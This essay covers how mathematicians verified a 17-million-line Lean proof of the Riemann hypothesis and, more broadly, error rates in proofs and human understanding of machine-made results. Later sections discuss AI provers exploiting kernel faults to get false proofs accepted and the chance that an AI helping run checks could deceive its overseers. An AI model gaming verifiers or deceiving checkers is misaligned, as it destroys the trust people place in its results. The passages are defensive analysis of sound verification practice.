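The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual way of stacking oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied on long computer calculations. After several years, the referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the calculations. If 50 theorems each had a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them were correct would be only about 61% by Dijkstra's formula.

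Hales responded by organising a formal proof, which took about 20 work-years. The table compares this proof with two other projects, using figures from Nie and colleagues and from Axiom. The odd-order theorem of Walter Feit and John Thompson was the first major step of the classification. According to Microsoft's *Theorem Proof Gains Acclaim*, a team led by Georges Gonthier spent more than six years formalising it.

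| Theorem | Proof by people | Formal proof | Lines of code | Time to formalize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-order theorem | 1963 | 2012 | about 150,000 | 6 years |
| Kepler conjecture | 1998 | 2014 | about 500,000 | 11 years |
| Classification | 2004 | 2026 | about 43.1 million | 24 days |

Nie and colleagues warn that line counts from different proof assistants are not comparable, and AI systems tend to write longer code than people do. The last column is more informative. Until recently, this level of rigour took years of experts' time, so a community could reach it for only a handful of theorems. The referees of the Kepler proof stopped short of certainty because ordinary refereeing could not make them any surer.

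### How common errors are

Nobody knows how many published proofs contain errors. The most useful count comes from a small sample of 51 reviews that the mathematician George Bergman wrote for Mathematical Reviews, a journal that reviews published papers. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport looked at these reviews and judged that Bergman had found an error in exactly a third of the papers. Lamport counted as an error any incorrect statement, in a proof or a result, that the author had believed to be correct.

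*Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (2022) says that about a third of refereed mathematics papers contain significant errors, and probably relies on the same count, in which 17 of 51 papers had errors. That sample is small. Even if it were random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 47%, and it was not random, since Bergman reviewed all 51 papers. The count may also be too low, because Lamport could include only the errors that Bergman noticed.

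In *From Euler to Today*, Rivin (2025) used AI to examine tens of thousands of papers and reported error rates between 3.6% and 13.6%, depending on the field. These figures deserve little weight, because Rivin gives the rate for category theory as 6.1% in one place and 0% in another, and reports no sample that people checked by hand. Rivin also lists seven faulty papers by Leonhard Euler, but in four of those cases the AI system's own mathematics was wrong too.

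*Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (Hales, 2013) quotes a much more pessimistic remark by Ralph Boas, a former executive editor of Mathematical Reviews, that proofs are wrong "half the time". Hales adds that incorrect proofs of correct statements are too numerous to catalogue. If he is right, there are far fewer false theorems than faulty proofs, and the classification fits this pattern.

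### Why the theorem survived its errors

The history of the classification can support either pessimism or optimism about long proofs. Experts used the published articles for decades without noticing false statements in them, and announced that the proof was complete when it wasn't, but their list of groups was correct.

Thirty-four serious problems in 15,000 pages is about one every 440 pages. Suppose each could have hidden a simple group missing from the list. If one in ten such problems did, the chance that all 34 would turn out to be harmless would be about 3%, so the true share is probably lower. If the share were one in fifty, the chance would be about 50%, and the theorem's survival would not be very surprising. We cannot tell from a single theorem whether the share is one in fifty or one in five thousand. For a proof ten times as long, with 340 such problems, a share of one in fifty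 would reduce the chance of survival to about one in a thousand.

There are good reasons to expect the share to be low. Nie and colleagues give several examples from their project at Tsinghua University, which formalized large parts of the classification separately from Axiom. In a book by Thomas Peterfalvi, one lemma is false as stated because it omits the condition that a certain number is odd. But he has already shown that the number is odd where he applies the lemma, so the mistake is harmless.

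Mathematicians also had evidence for the list that didn't depend on the proof. *On Finite Simple Groups and Their Classification* (Solomon, 1995) describes how they found 21 new sporadic groups between 1965 and 1974, often predicting a group years before anyone confirmed that it existed. They predicted the Monster, for instance, in 1973 and constructed it in 1980. After that, the discoveries stopped. If the list had been badly incomplete, people who knew how to find such groups would probably have found another. Solomon told Plus that a new one would embarrass many people in the field, so they had a reason to take any candidate seriously.

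Experts who already know what a definition has to mean can also correct a mistake in it without noticing. Two standard books on the odd-order theorem contain the same error in a definition, where a condition uses the group *M* instead of the group *H*. The Tsinghua team's AI system repeatedly tried and failed to prove a result from the printed definition. People then read the book's own proof and saw that it needed *H*.

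The same habit makes experts worse at finding errors, because a second reader with the same intuitions will overlook the same letter. Bernstein quotes Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky's warning that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments they know to be correct. Although an intuition shared by a whole field is very useful when it is right, extra readers from that field add confidence but little evidence when it is wrong.

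Published proofs have sometimes been wrong. Jan-Erik Roos published a theorem in 1961 that many people knew and used, and Amnon Neeman described a counterexample in 2002. Semyon Alesker withdrew a theorem eight years after it appeared in the Annals of Mathematics, one of the most respected journals in the field, and wrote that he and his colleagues did not know whether it was true. Phillip Rogaway published a security proof in 2004 for an encryption method called OCB2, which became an international standard. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found an error in the proof and presented practical attacks on the method. Errors can also spread. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (Brent, 2021) describes a mistake in a refereed journal that led at least one other author into further mistakes.

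These failures come from Bernstein's and Brent's collections of errors, so we can't use them to estimate how often theorems fail. The classification, the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture are biased in the opposite direction, because people spend years formalizing a theorem only if they are already fairly sure it is true. If somebody had found a 27th sporadic group in 1990, the old list would now count as a failed theorem, and nobody would have tried to formalize its proof. Famous theorems are also used far more than ordinary ones, which gives people more chances to notice a false consequence, whereas a lemma that three people have read has had almost no such testing.

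A better estimate would need a sample of theorems not chosen for being famous or wrong. This may soon be possible, because AI has made formalization much easier. Hales reports that Jared Lichtman launched the Mathematics Autoformalization Project in September 2026 to translate all known mathematics into formal code. If the project also records which theorems turn out to be false and which proofs needed a new argument, mathematicians will be able to measure how often a theorem with a faulty proof is false.

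## How the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis was checked

Mathematicians took about a day to decide whether to believe the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026. Nobody had read the proof, so they had to rely on computer checks alone. By contrast, they had read most of the classification, and largely believed it, decades before a computer checked it.

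The zeta function has a value for every complex number (a number with a real part and an imaginary part) except 1. It is zero at every negative even number (−2, −4, −6 and so on), and mathematicians call these the trivial zeros. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½. If this is true, the number of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

Alpöge published only the Lean code, which consists of 175,187 files without a single comment. He and Claude had also produced a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, which would take about 68 years to read at ten pages a day. He withheld it because, as he writes in his announcement, he considers such a document "slop" and had not yet mastered much of the mathematics.

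On the same day, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that within about eight hours, readers had used AI models to find problems in the draft and had told Vakil. These problems put the draft in doubt, whereas by the next day the Lean community had "full confidence" in the 17-million-line proof, even though nobody could read it.

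Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard had published four questions on Xena for people to ask before they believe AI-generated Lean code:

1. Does the Lean statement match the theorem as mathematicians state it?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a fault in Lean's kernel?

Only people can answer the first of the four questions, but they can use software to answer the other three. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof on 21 November by going through all four.

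### Reading the statement

Buzzard's misstatement of Fermat's Last Theorem shows why someone has to read the statement. It allows zeros, so 0³ + 5³ = 5³ refutes it, but Lean still compiles it because a definition only has to be well formed, not true. Requiring *a* and *b* to be positive fixes it.

As with the definitions in the classification, a mistake that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous than one that makes it false. If the author had excluded zero but written "*n* is a multiple of 4" instead of "*n* is at least 3", the statement would be true, and an argument of Fermat's would prove it. The kernel would accept that proof, and a careless reader might believe Lean had verified the whole theorem.

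Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is much safer, since it is only two lines long and experts had vetted it before anyone had a proof. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of *s* is ½. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* works out the effect of removing each condition. Without the condition on negative even numbers, the statement is false, because −2 is a zero and its real part is not ½.

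The condition that *s* is not 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. Lean also defines 1/0 as 0, which gives Mathlib's zeta function a meaningless value of about −0.977 at 1. David Loeffler's first version of the statement omitted the condition, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. The omission turned out to make no difference, because the value isn't 0. If it had been 0, the number 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the hypothesis as stated in Lean would have been false.

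Alpöge's code also proves four related theorems, most of them about *Dirichlet L-functions*, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in arithmetic progressions. Two of these theorems cover only zeros with a real part strictly between 0 and 1. The first would be false if it also allowed a real part of 0, because one of the simplest Dirichlet L-functions, the zeta function multiplied by 1 − 2⁻ˢ, has infinitely many zeros with real part 0, including *s* = 0. As Maier points out, mathematicians often use the name "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" for a claim about much broader families of functions, which this proof doesn't cover.

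A person can see what all five theorems state by reading only about twenty lines, although those lines rely on Mathlib's definitions. Some other statements require far more reading. Buzzard reports on Xena that a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. The classification of finite simple groups needs about 5,600 lines, as described earlier.

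How hard a statement is to check therefore depends more on how many of its terms people have already defined and vetted than on how deep the theorem is. De Moura estimated in May 2026 that Mathlib needed fewer than 1,000 more definitions to cover all of modern research. If experts vet those definitions too, most future statements could be about as easy to read as that of the Riemann hypothesis. If AI systems write the definitions and nobody reads them, longer statements will remain much less certain than their proofs.

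### Compiling the code

When Lean compiles a project, it runs the tactics in each file and assembles the complete proofs. This can require a very large computer. Anthropic had asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but his own machine ran out of memory compiling it. He told Anthropic that he couldn't say anything about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

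Compiling can also be dangerous, because Lean code can run other commands while it compiles. Buzzard therefore put the code in a *sandbox*, an isolated part of the computer where it could not, for example, delete his files.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 files of the proof without errors on the day of its release (Sutherland 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Within a day, dozens of other people had compiled them too and obtained exactly the same proof.

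Lean code can compile without containing a real proof. Users can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof so they can continue with the rest of a project. They can also declare new axioms, so someone could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one step. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and any use of "sorry" appears in that list as an axiom. For all five theorems, the list contained only Lean's three standard axioms.

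Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files the proof used were identical, byte for byte, to the official copies. This check was needed because someone could have made the theorem easier to prove by quietly altering Mathlib's definition of the zeta function.

### Comparing the statements

Lean users can add their own notation, and a dishonest user could do so to make a familiar line mean something else. The words "Riemann hypothesis" in Alpöge's files were therefore not enough to show what he had proved.

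Lean's developers provide a tool called *comparator* for this problem. Someone who doesn't trust the proof writes a *challenge* file, which contains the statement without a proof. In one of de Moura's examples, a solution must define a number called "large" and prove that 37 is less than "large". An acceptable solution defines "large" as 38 and proves that 37 is less than 38. Comparator would reject a solution that proved that 7 is less than 38 instead.

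The Lean Language Reference explains how comparator handles code that may be malicious. Comparator compiles the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports the result as plain data, which can't run commands. Outside the sandbox, it has the kernel check the exported proof and compares what was proved with the challenge.

Community members wrote a challenge that gives the five statements using only Mathlib. The statements, exported with all the definitions they depend on, take up 351 megabytes, while the exported proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes, about 175 times as much. Comparator and a separate tool built into the con-leche checker both confirmed that the proof's five theorems match the challenge.

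### Checking with several kernels

A single faulty kernel could accept a false proof, so volunteers checked this one with several. The Lean and Mathlib communities and Sutherland reported these results:

| Checker | How it differs from the others | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | The kernel that Lean's users rely on every day | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda | Independent program in another language, Rust | Accepted the exported proof in 28 minutes |
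| lean4lean | Written in Lean, follows the official kernel closely | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| con-leche | Written in Lean, comes with a proof of its own soundness | Accepted the exported proof in just over 3 minutes |
| con-ron | Translation of con-leche into Rust | Accepted the exported proof |

No checker rejected any part of the proof, but not every check went smoothly. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean at the time returned no verdict because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof. A newer version of con-leche did support it. Lean4lean could not finish five files until Sutherland raised its limit on the number of steps. On the morning of 22 November, Lean's official kernel had accepted every file separately but was still checking the whole exported proof, according to Maier.

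Con-leche's soundness proof translates Lean's logic into set theory. It shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, there are sets that behave exactly as those definitions and theorems require. If set theory is consistent, no sets can make 0 equal to 1, so con-leche can't accept a proof that they are equal. The soundness proof therefore rules out every programming mistake in con-leche that could make it accept a false proof.

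It doesn't rule out mistakes in the compiler, the program that turns con-leche's code into something a computer can run. Joachim Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. De Moura thinks the two languages' compilers are very unlikely to contain the same fault.

The verification is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's soundness proof. If that kernel is faulty, it might have accepted a faulty soundness proof. Even then, con-leche would accept a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis only if con-leche itself had a fault that the false proof exploited.

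On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the original proof in about 76,000 lines, less than a 200th of its length. Rubinstein reports that comparator and six kernels, including a stricter version of the official one, accepted the rewritten proof after five hours. The five statements have the same text in both versions, but the versions use slightly different editions of Mathlib, and Sutherland noted that nobody had formally checked whether the two sets of definitions are equivalent. This small gap doesn't affect the original proof, which had already passed its own comparison.

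### The kernel fault of July 2026

Ramana Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, described earlier, is an example of what these extra kernels protect against. He published it on 25 July 2026. Lean's developers did not know exactly what was wrong until 28 July, when Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the fault. They had a fix within an hour.

The fault was in how the kernel checked definitions of complicated data types. Such a definition can include information that it never uses, and the kernel discarded some of this information without checking it. Nonsense could therefore pass the kernel's checks, and someone could later use it to derive a contradiction. This is the worst kind of fault Lean can have, because a contradiction can be used to prove any statement, including both the Collatz conjecture and its negation.

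Lean's ordinary front end, which translates what users write, would have rejected the nonsensical definition, but the false proof bypassed the front end and sent the definition straight to the kernel. De Moura rejects the suggestion that Lean should forbid this. He argues that the kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself, because an attacker could also edit the compiled files directly. Maier notes that some of the Riemann proof's code also skips the front end's checks, leaving the kernel as the only safeguard. Code may do this for innocent reasons, but it makes the results from the other kernels more important.

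The out-of-date copy of nanoda accepted the false proof because of a different fault, which its developers had fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. The old nanoda wrongly allowed the part that Lean's kernel never examined. Kumar thinks this overlap was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model he used had seen the report of nanoda's fault.

An AI system for cybersecurity at OpenAI then found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. This partly answers Lawrence Paulson, who had written on Machine Logic that he knew of no such case. It is not quite the kind of case he had in mind, because nobody had used these mistakes in a published proof, but checking with a second kernel would have exposed any proof that did.

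Other parts of Lean have faults too. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits described a fault in the code Lean uses to handle text, which its staff had found with help from GPT-5.6. Ilunga (2026) explains in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* that the fault could make Lean display the marks of a checked proof beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The kernel's logic was sound, but a user who relied on those marks would have been misled. The Riemann proof was written for version 4.33.1 of Lean, which has this fault. Nanoda doesn't have it because it is a separate program in another language, so its result is useful here as well.

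These faults matter more when a capable AI system searches for proofs. A human mathematician wants to know whether a theorem is true, but developers often train AI systems by rewarding them when the kernel accepts their work. De Moura warns that such systems "will exploit every shortcut", and a contradiction in the kernel would let them prove any statement, including false ones.

Suppose a system has a 1 in 100 chance of finding a real proof of some theorem, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a kernel fault instead. About 1% of the proofs the kernel accepts would then be worthless. If the theorem were so hard that the chance of finding a real proof was also 1 in 10,000, half of the accepted proofs would be worthless. Acceptance by the kernel is therefore weakest as evidence for the hardest theorems, where people need that evidence most.

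Extra kernels make an undetected fault much less likely, but we can't simply multiply each kernel's chance of failure. Lean4lean had the same fault as the official kernel in July because part of it was a direct copy, and a system that can find a fault in one checker may be able to find one in another. Breitner and his colleagues have now collected 36 checkers, and an attacker would have to fool every one that people actually run.

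### When a paper comes with Lean code

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 shows what can go wrong when people skip Buzzard's questions. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code and reports on Xena that for around 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. In those cases, a reader who took the presence of Lean code to mean that Lean had verified the main result would be mistaken.

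One paper, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. Its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper, though Buzzard considers even that impressive. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard suspects that OpenAI published the papers before some of the formalizations were complete. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that the code for another OpenAI document, about the homotopy hypothesis, also doesn't prove the main theorem.

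OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error. It wouldn't be fair to compare this rate, three out of roughly 400, with the far higher error rates that earlier studies found in human papers. OpenAI's papers had been public for only about five weeks when Buzzard wrote, and probably nobody had read most of them closely. He adds that he had no reason to expect the papers with Lean code to fail his tests, but for many of them, nobody had done the tests yet.

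Code that proves the right theorem may still not support the argument in the paper. For example, in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean a deliberately wrong proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the correct value is 1. ChatGPT used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), so Lean verified the theorem but not the proof they had submitted.

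They found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can become infinite in a finite time. One step of the written proof needs information about four more derivatives (successive rates of change) of a function than it draws conclusions about. The Lean proof needs five, so Lean verified a weaker claim than the paper's. Elsewhere, the Lean code uses a different argument and reaches a different bound. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct. But a mathematician who uses one of these intermediate results from the paper can't assume that Lean has checked it.

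They also argue that no program can translate all mathematical writing faithfully, because resolving its ambiguities is in general harder than deciding whether programs halt. Like Rice's theorem, this result is about every possible text, so it doesn't prevent people from agreeing on what twenty particular lines mean. But it is a good reason to doubt that software will ever make human readers unnecessary for this job.

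Torres notes that the Riemann proof avoided the mismatch between code and paper because there was no paper. Anyone who now writes an explanation of the proof will have to show separately that the explanation is correct.

### What people had to trust

Nobody had to trust Alpöge's judgement or Claude's reasoning. People who believe the Riemann hypothesis because of these checks are relying on the following:

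- The twenty or so lines of statements, and the Mathlib definitions they use, mean what mathematicians mean. This depends on human readers, who know the subject well and had every reason to look for mistakes.
- Lean's logic is consistent. This is true if standard set theory, with the additional large infinite sets mentioned earlier, is consistent.
- At least one of the kernels judged the proof correctly. The others could all be faulty without making the theorem doubtful.
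- The compiler and other software beneath that kernel worked properly. Checkers in different languages make an undetected fault here much less likely.
- The comparison tools worked, and the exported challenge faithfully represented the five statements. A mistake in exporting the proof would matter less, because the kernels check the exported version itself.
- The computers did not all make the same error. Dozens of people compiled the code on different machines, so an accident of this kind is hard to imagine.
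- The people who ran the checks reported them honestly. Anyone who doubts this can repeat them with about 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 gigabytes of disk space, by Sutherland's estimate.

Claude found much of the proof, it wrote con-leche and the proof of con-leche's soundness under Breitner's supervision, and both Sutherland and Rubinstein used it to run their checks. If Claude had been trying to deceive people, it would have had several opportunities. But Chris Bailey wrote nanoda, and anyone can use the published files to run it without Claude's help. When people check the work of a system more capable than themselves, they should probably always keep at least one checker that the system did not write and does not operate.

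## How far people come to understand what machines produce

By early December 2026 mathematicians were confident that the Riemann proof was correct, but they had only begun to work out why. They may catch up, if understanding just takes longer than checking, or machines may be able to produce designs that people will never understand. Two weeks of work on one proof can't show which is true. Game-playing programs and machine-designed circuits are better evidence in one respect, because people have studied some of them for years.

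### The Riemann proof after two weeks

Mathematicians had an outline of the proof within days. Bartosz Naskręcki divided it into 14 components in an online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A certain weighted sum over the primes up to *x* never rises much above √*x*, at least within some ranges of *x*. There are such ranges as far along the number line as anyone cares to go.
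2. A zero of the zeta function with real part greater than ½ would be inconsistent with that limit, so no such zero exists.
3. The non-trivial zeros are symmetric about the line with real part ½. A zero to the left of the line would have a partner to the right, so all of them are on the line.

Experts understand the second and third steps well, and Lean has checked them separately with the first step as an assumption. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step, which uses chains of about √*x* *theta lifts*, each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another. For *x* = 1,000,000, a chain has about 1,000 lifts.

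The explanations people have written so far stop at about this point. Rubinstein's guide, written with the help of three AI systems, leaves unproved the thirteen hypotheses it needs for the limit in the first step. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation of the hypothesis from a similar limit, but states that the arithmetic bound behind it is not derived there. According to *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account that lists the steps it takes on trust. McBurnett also quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying on 24 November, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

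Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that on 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the main lecture theatre of Cambridge's mathematics department to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne.

The proof's length was a poor guide to how hard it will be to understand. Alpöge had said that his unpublished prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but he later admitted that this was a joke and that he had deliberately padded it. In *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Landymore (2026) gives the real figure as about 60,000. At ten pages a day, reading it would take 16 years instead of 68.

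Most of the code isn't part of the main argument either. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of it. The rest builds tools for that argument, including a lot of established mathematics that Lean's library lacked. Volunteers tried to shorten the proof by automatically deleting whatever the final theorems didn't use, but this removed at most 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled. Luke Sernau's team at Anthropic had to rewrite the proof to get it down to 76,000 lines. Jay converts lines to pages at the original proof's rate and estimates that the rewritten version would fill fewer than 1,300 pages. With the corrected page count for the original, the same method gives about 310. This is very rough, because compact code packs more into each line, but a specialist could read a book of that length in a few months.

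The proof's breadth may be a bigger obstacle. For *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Tony Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, used Claude to sort the steps of five formal proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof covers 12 fields, more than any of the other four, and 29% of the links between its steps join different fields. The sorting relied mainly on the names of files and results, so these numbers are approximate. If they are roughly right, few individuals will know all the mathematics involved. But 71% of the links stay within a field, which suggests that a group of specialists could divide the work.

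Someone who understands a proof should be able to adapt it, and there is some early evidence of this. Within ten days of the announcement, the company Axiom had adapted the method to the extended Riemann hypothesis for families of number systems, although McBurnett notes that the result still depends on three published theorems. Whoever or whatever adapted the proof evidently knew which parts could change, but because Axiom works with AI agents, it's hard to say how much of that knowledge any person has.

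### Proofs rewritten for readers

AI systems can also help explain proofs. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. It states, roughly, that distinguishing puzzles in which almost all the rules can hold together from puzzles in which almost none can is as hard as any problem in NP. theHigherGeometer quotes a writer who found most or all of OpenAI's papers in that release hard to read, even for experts. According to this writer, someone called Lance asked Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one. The writer wonders why OpenAI hadn't done the same.

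So at least some machine-made proofs are hard to read only because nobody asked for a readable one. Stan Letovsky, who wrote a doctoral thesis on program understanding in the 1980s, proposes in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026) that a proof is easier to understand if it is shorter, not counting whatever is already in a library that readers share. An AI system can make a proof longer than necessary by repeating a pattern many times without naming it. Someone can shorten the proof by defining the pattern once and replacing every copy with its name. Zador similarly suggests that people feel they understand a theory when it is small enough to run in their heads.

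This explains why people cannot hope to understand 17 million lines, but the rewritten Riemann proof shows that shorter is not always clearer. Sernau's team also published an edition for people to read, with a reading guide. At about 300,000 lines, it is four times as long as the compact edition. Letovsky allows that there may be criteria besides size, and one of them is probably whether the reader can tell what each part is for.

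AI systems don't yet reliably produce good explanations. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom McBurnett cites, calls their record on exposition "decidedly mixed", because they tend to cover trivial points at length and interesting ones too briefly. A polished explanation could also make readers even more likely to overrate their understanding.

### Results that people can check by reading

Some AI results are short enough that none of this is necessary. One is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture was that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant is a constant other than zero, another polynomial map undoes it. The map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*), for example, satisfies the conjecture. Its determinant, which measures how much it stretches areas near each point, is 1 everywhere, and the polynomial map that sends (*u*, *v*) to (*u*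 − *v*², *v*) undoes it.

A counterexample needs a constant determinant and two different points that the map sends to the same place, since no map can then undo it. Anyone with algebra software can check both facts quickly. Checking them does not explain why these polynomials work when so many earlier attempts failed, so even here people can verify the result before they fully understand it. But a reader can see the whole counterexample at once, change a coefficient and see what stops working.

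The second example is Anthropic's answer to the invariant subspace problem, which Claude found and the company posted on 2 December. The problem asks whether a bounded linear operator, which transforms the points of a space in an orderly way, must map some smaller part of the space into itself, as a spinning ball's rotation does with its axis. For a Hilbert space, the standard kind of infinite-dimensional space, the paper constructs an operator that does not. A computer has checked the proof, but at five pages it is also short enough for a specialist to follow in the ordinary way.

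Within two weeks, Anthropic's models produced both one of the longest proofs in mathematics and one of the shorter answers to a famous problem. We can infer little about how readable a result will be from how capable its finder is. It matters more whether a short argument exists and whether anyone has looked for it. The Riemann hypothesis may have no short proof, but Alpöge himself expects the argument to become far simpler.

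### Learning from chess and Go programs

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. In 2025 Lisa Schut and colleagues published *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, which reports an experiment on whether the best human players could learn something from AlphaZero that people didn't already know.

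1. The researchers looked for patterns in the network's internal numbers that distinguish the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from those it rejected. They treated each such pattern as a possible concept.
2. They kept the concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from example positions.
3. They discarded concepts that were already well represented in human games.
4. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, and tried new positions based on the same concepts.

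All four grandmasters did better on the new positions than they had at first. The researchers had given them only examples of each concept, without a definition, so they had to work out the common idea themselves.

This is probably the most direct evidence that people can learn new ideas from a system stronger than themselves, but the study is small, and some of the improvement could have come from practice. In the second step, the researchers kept only concepts that a weaker player could learn, which removed those most likely to be beyond people. The experiment therefore shows that some of AlphaZero's knowledge was new and teachable, but not how much of the rest is.

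Go provides evidence on a larger scale. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023) used a later program to rate 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves changed little for decades, then rose after superhuman programs appeared. Professionals also played more moves that nobody had tried before in the same position, and those moves were better than earlier novelties.

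Some professionals probably improved only by memorising programs' moves, which a program that rates moves will naturally score highly. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found that the improvement was greatest early in the game, where the same positions recur and memory helps most. But the essayist Henrik Karlsson reports Shin and colleagues' estimate that only about 40% of the improvement came from moves that players could have memorised. The rest came from moves that differed from the program's choice, and a person has to have learned something more general to play those well.

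The kind of access people had to the programs also seems to have mattered. In an earlier paper, Shin and colleagues found that professionals improved more from using open-source programs than from seeing AlphaGo's moves, plausibly because the open-source programs let them explore alternatives and see how the program rated each one.

None of this meant that people understood the programs themselves. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). Ordinary amateurs could beat their program, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It let KataGo surround a small group of stones with a large ring, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not defend the ring until it was too late to save it.

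A strong human player would have anticipated this. Experts had used KataGo for years without discovering the weakness, because sensible players rarely create such positions. Once the researchers had found it, people could learn to exploit it. Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur on the team, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested several ways of repairing the program, but newly trained opponents beat every repaired version.

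Professionals who could explain many of KataGo's moves therefore understood well how it plays Go against people, but understood poorly when it would fail. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to judge an AI system by watching its normal work. More hopefully, a much weaker program found the fault, and people understood it well enough to use it.

### Circuits that nobody designed by hand

Adrian Thompson's circuit was hard to understand despite its small size. In 1996 Thompson, then at the University of Sussex, wanted a circuit that could tell a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. He used a chip whose connections can be reconfigured by software, and limited the circuit to 100 of the chip's cells. A computer generated 50 random configurations, tested each on the real chip, and bred new ones from the best by combining and slightly altering them. After a few thousand generations,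 the circuit gave a steady high output for one tone and a steady low output for the other.

An engineer would normally give such a circuit a clock to time the signals, because a cell responds in billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the tones vary. Thompson had not provided a clock. He found that the circuit worked less well when he fixed the values of several cells, even though those cells had no connection through which they could affect the output. It also worked less well on a different part of the same chip, and outside the temperature range in which it had evolved.

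The evolved circuit relied on physical properties of the chip that digital designers deliberately ignore. Engineers can usually treat a chip as a set of switches that are on or off, but that simplification did not work for this circuit. In *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics* (1999), Thompson and Paul Layzell worked out in detail how loops in the circuit amplified a very small effect into a clean output. They ruled out most explanations of the small effect itself, such as heating, but did not identify it.

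Three years of study explained most of a 100-cell circuit but not its central timing mechanism. This may be the best example of people failing to understand a design for a reason other than its length. Better measurements might have revealed the mechanism, and few people had a reason to keep looking, so the case doesn't show that it is beyond human understanding. Thompson's practical solution was to change the conditions of evolution, which had originally required only that a circuit work on one chip in one room. He and Layzell tested candidates on several chips at different temperatures, and the resulting circuits did not depend on the peculiarities of one chip.

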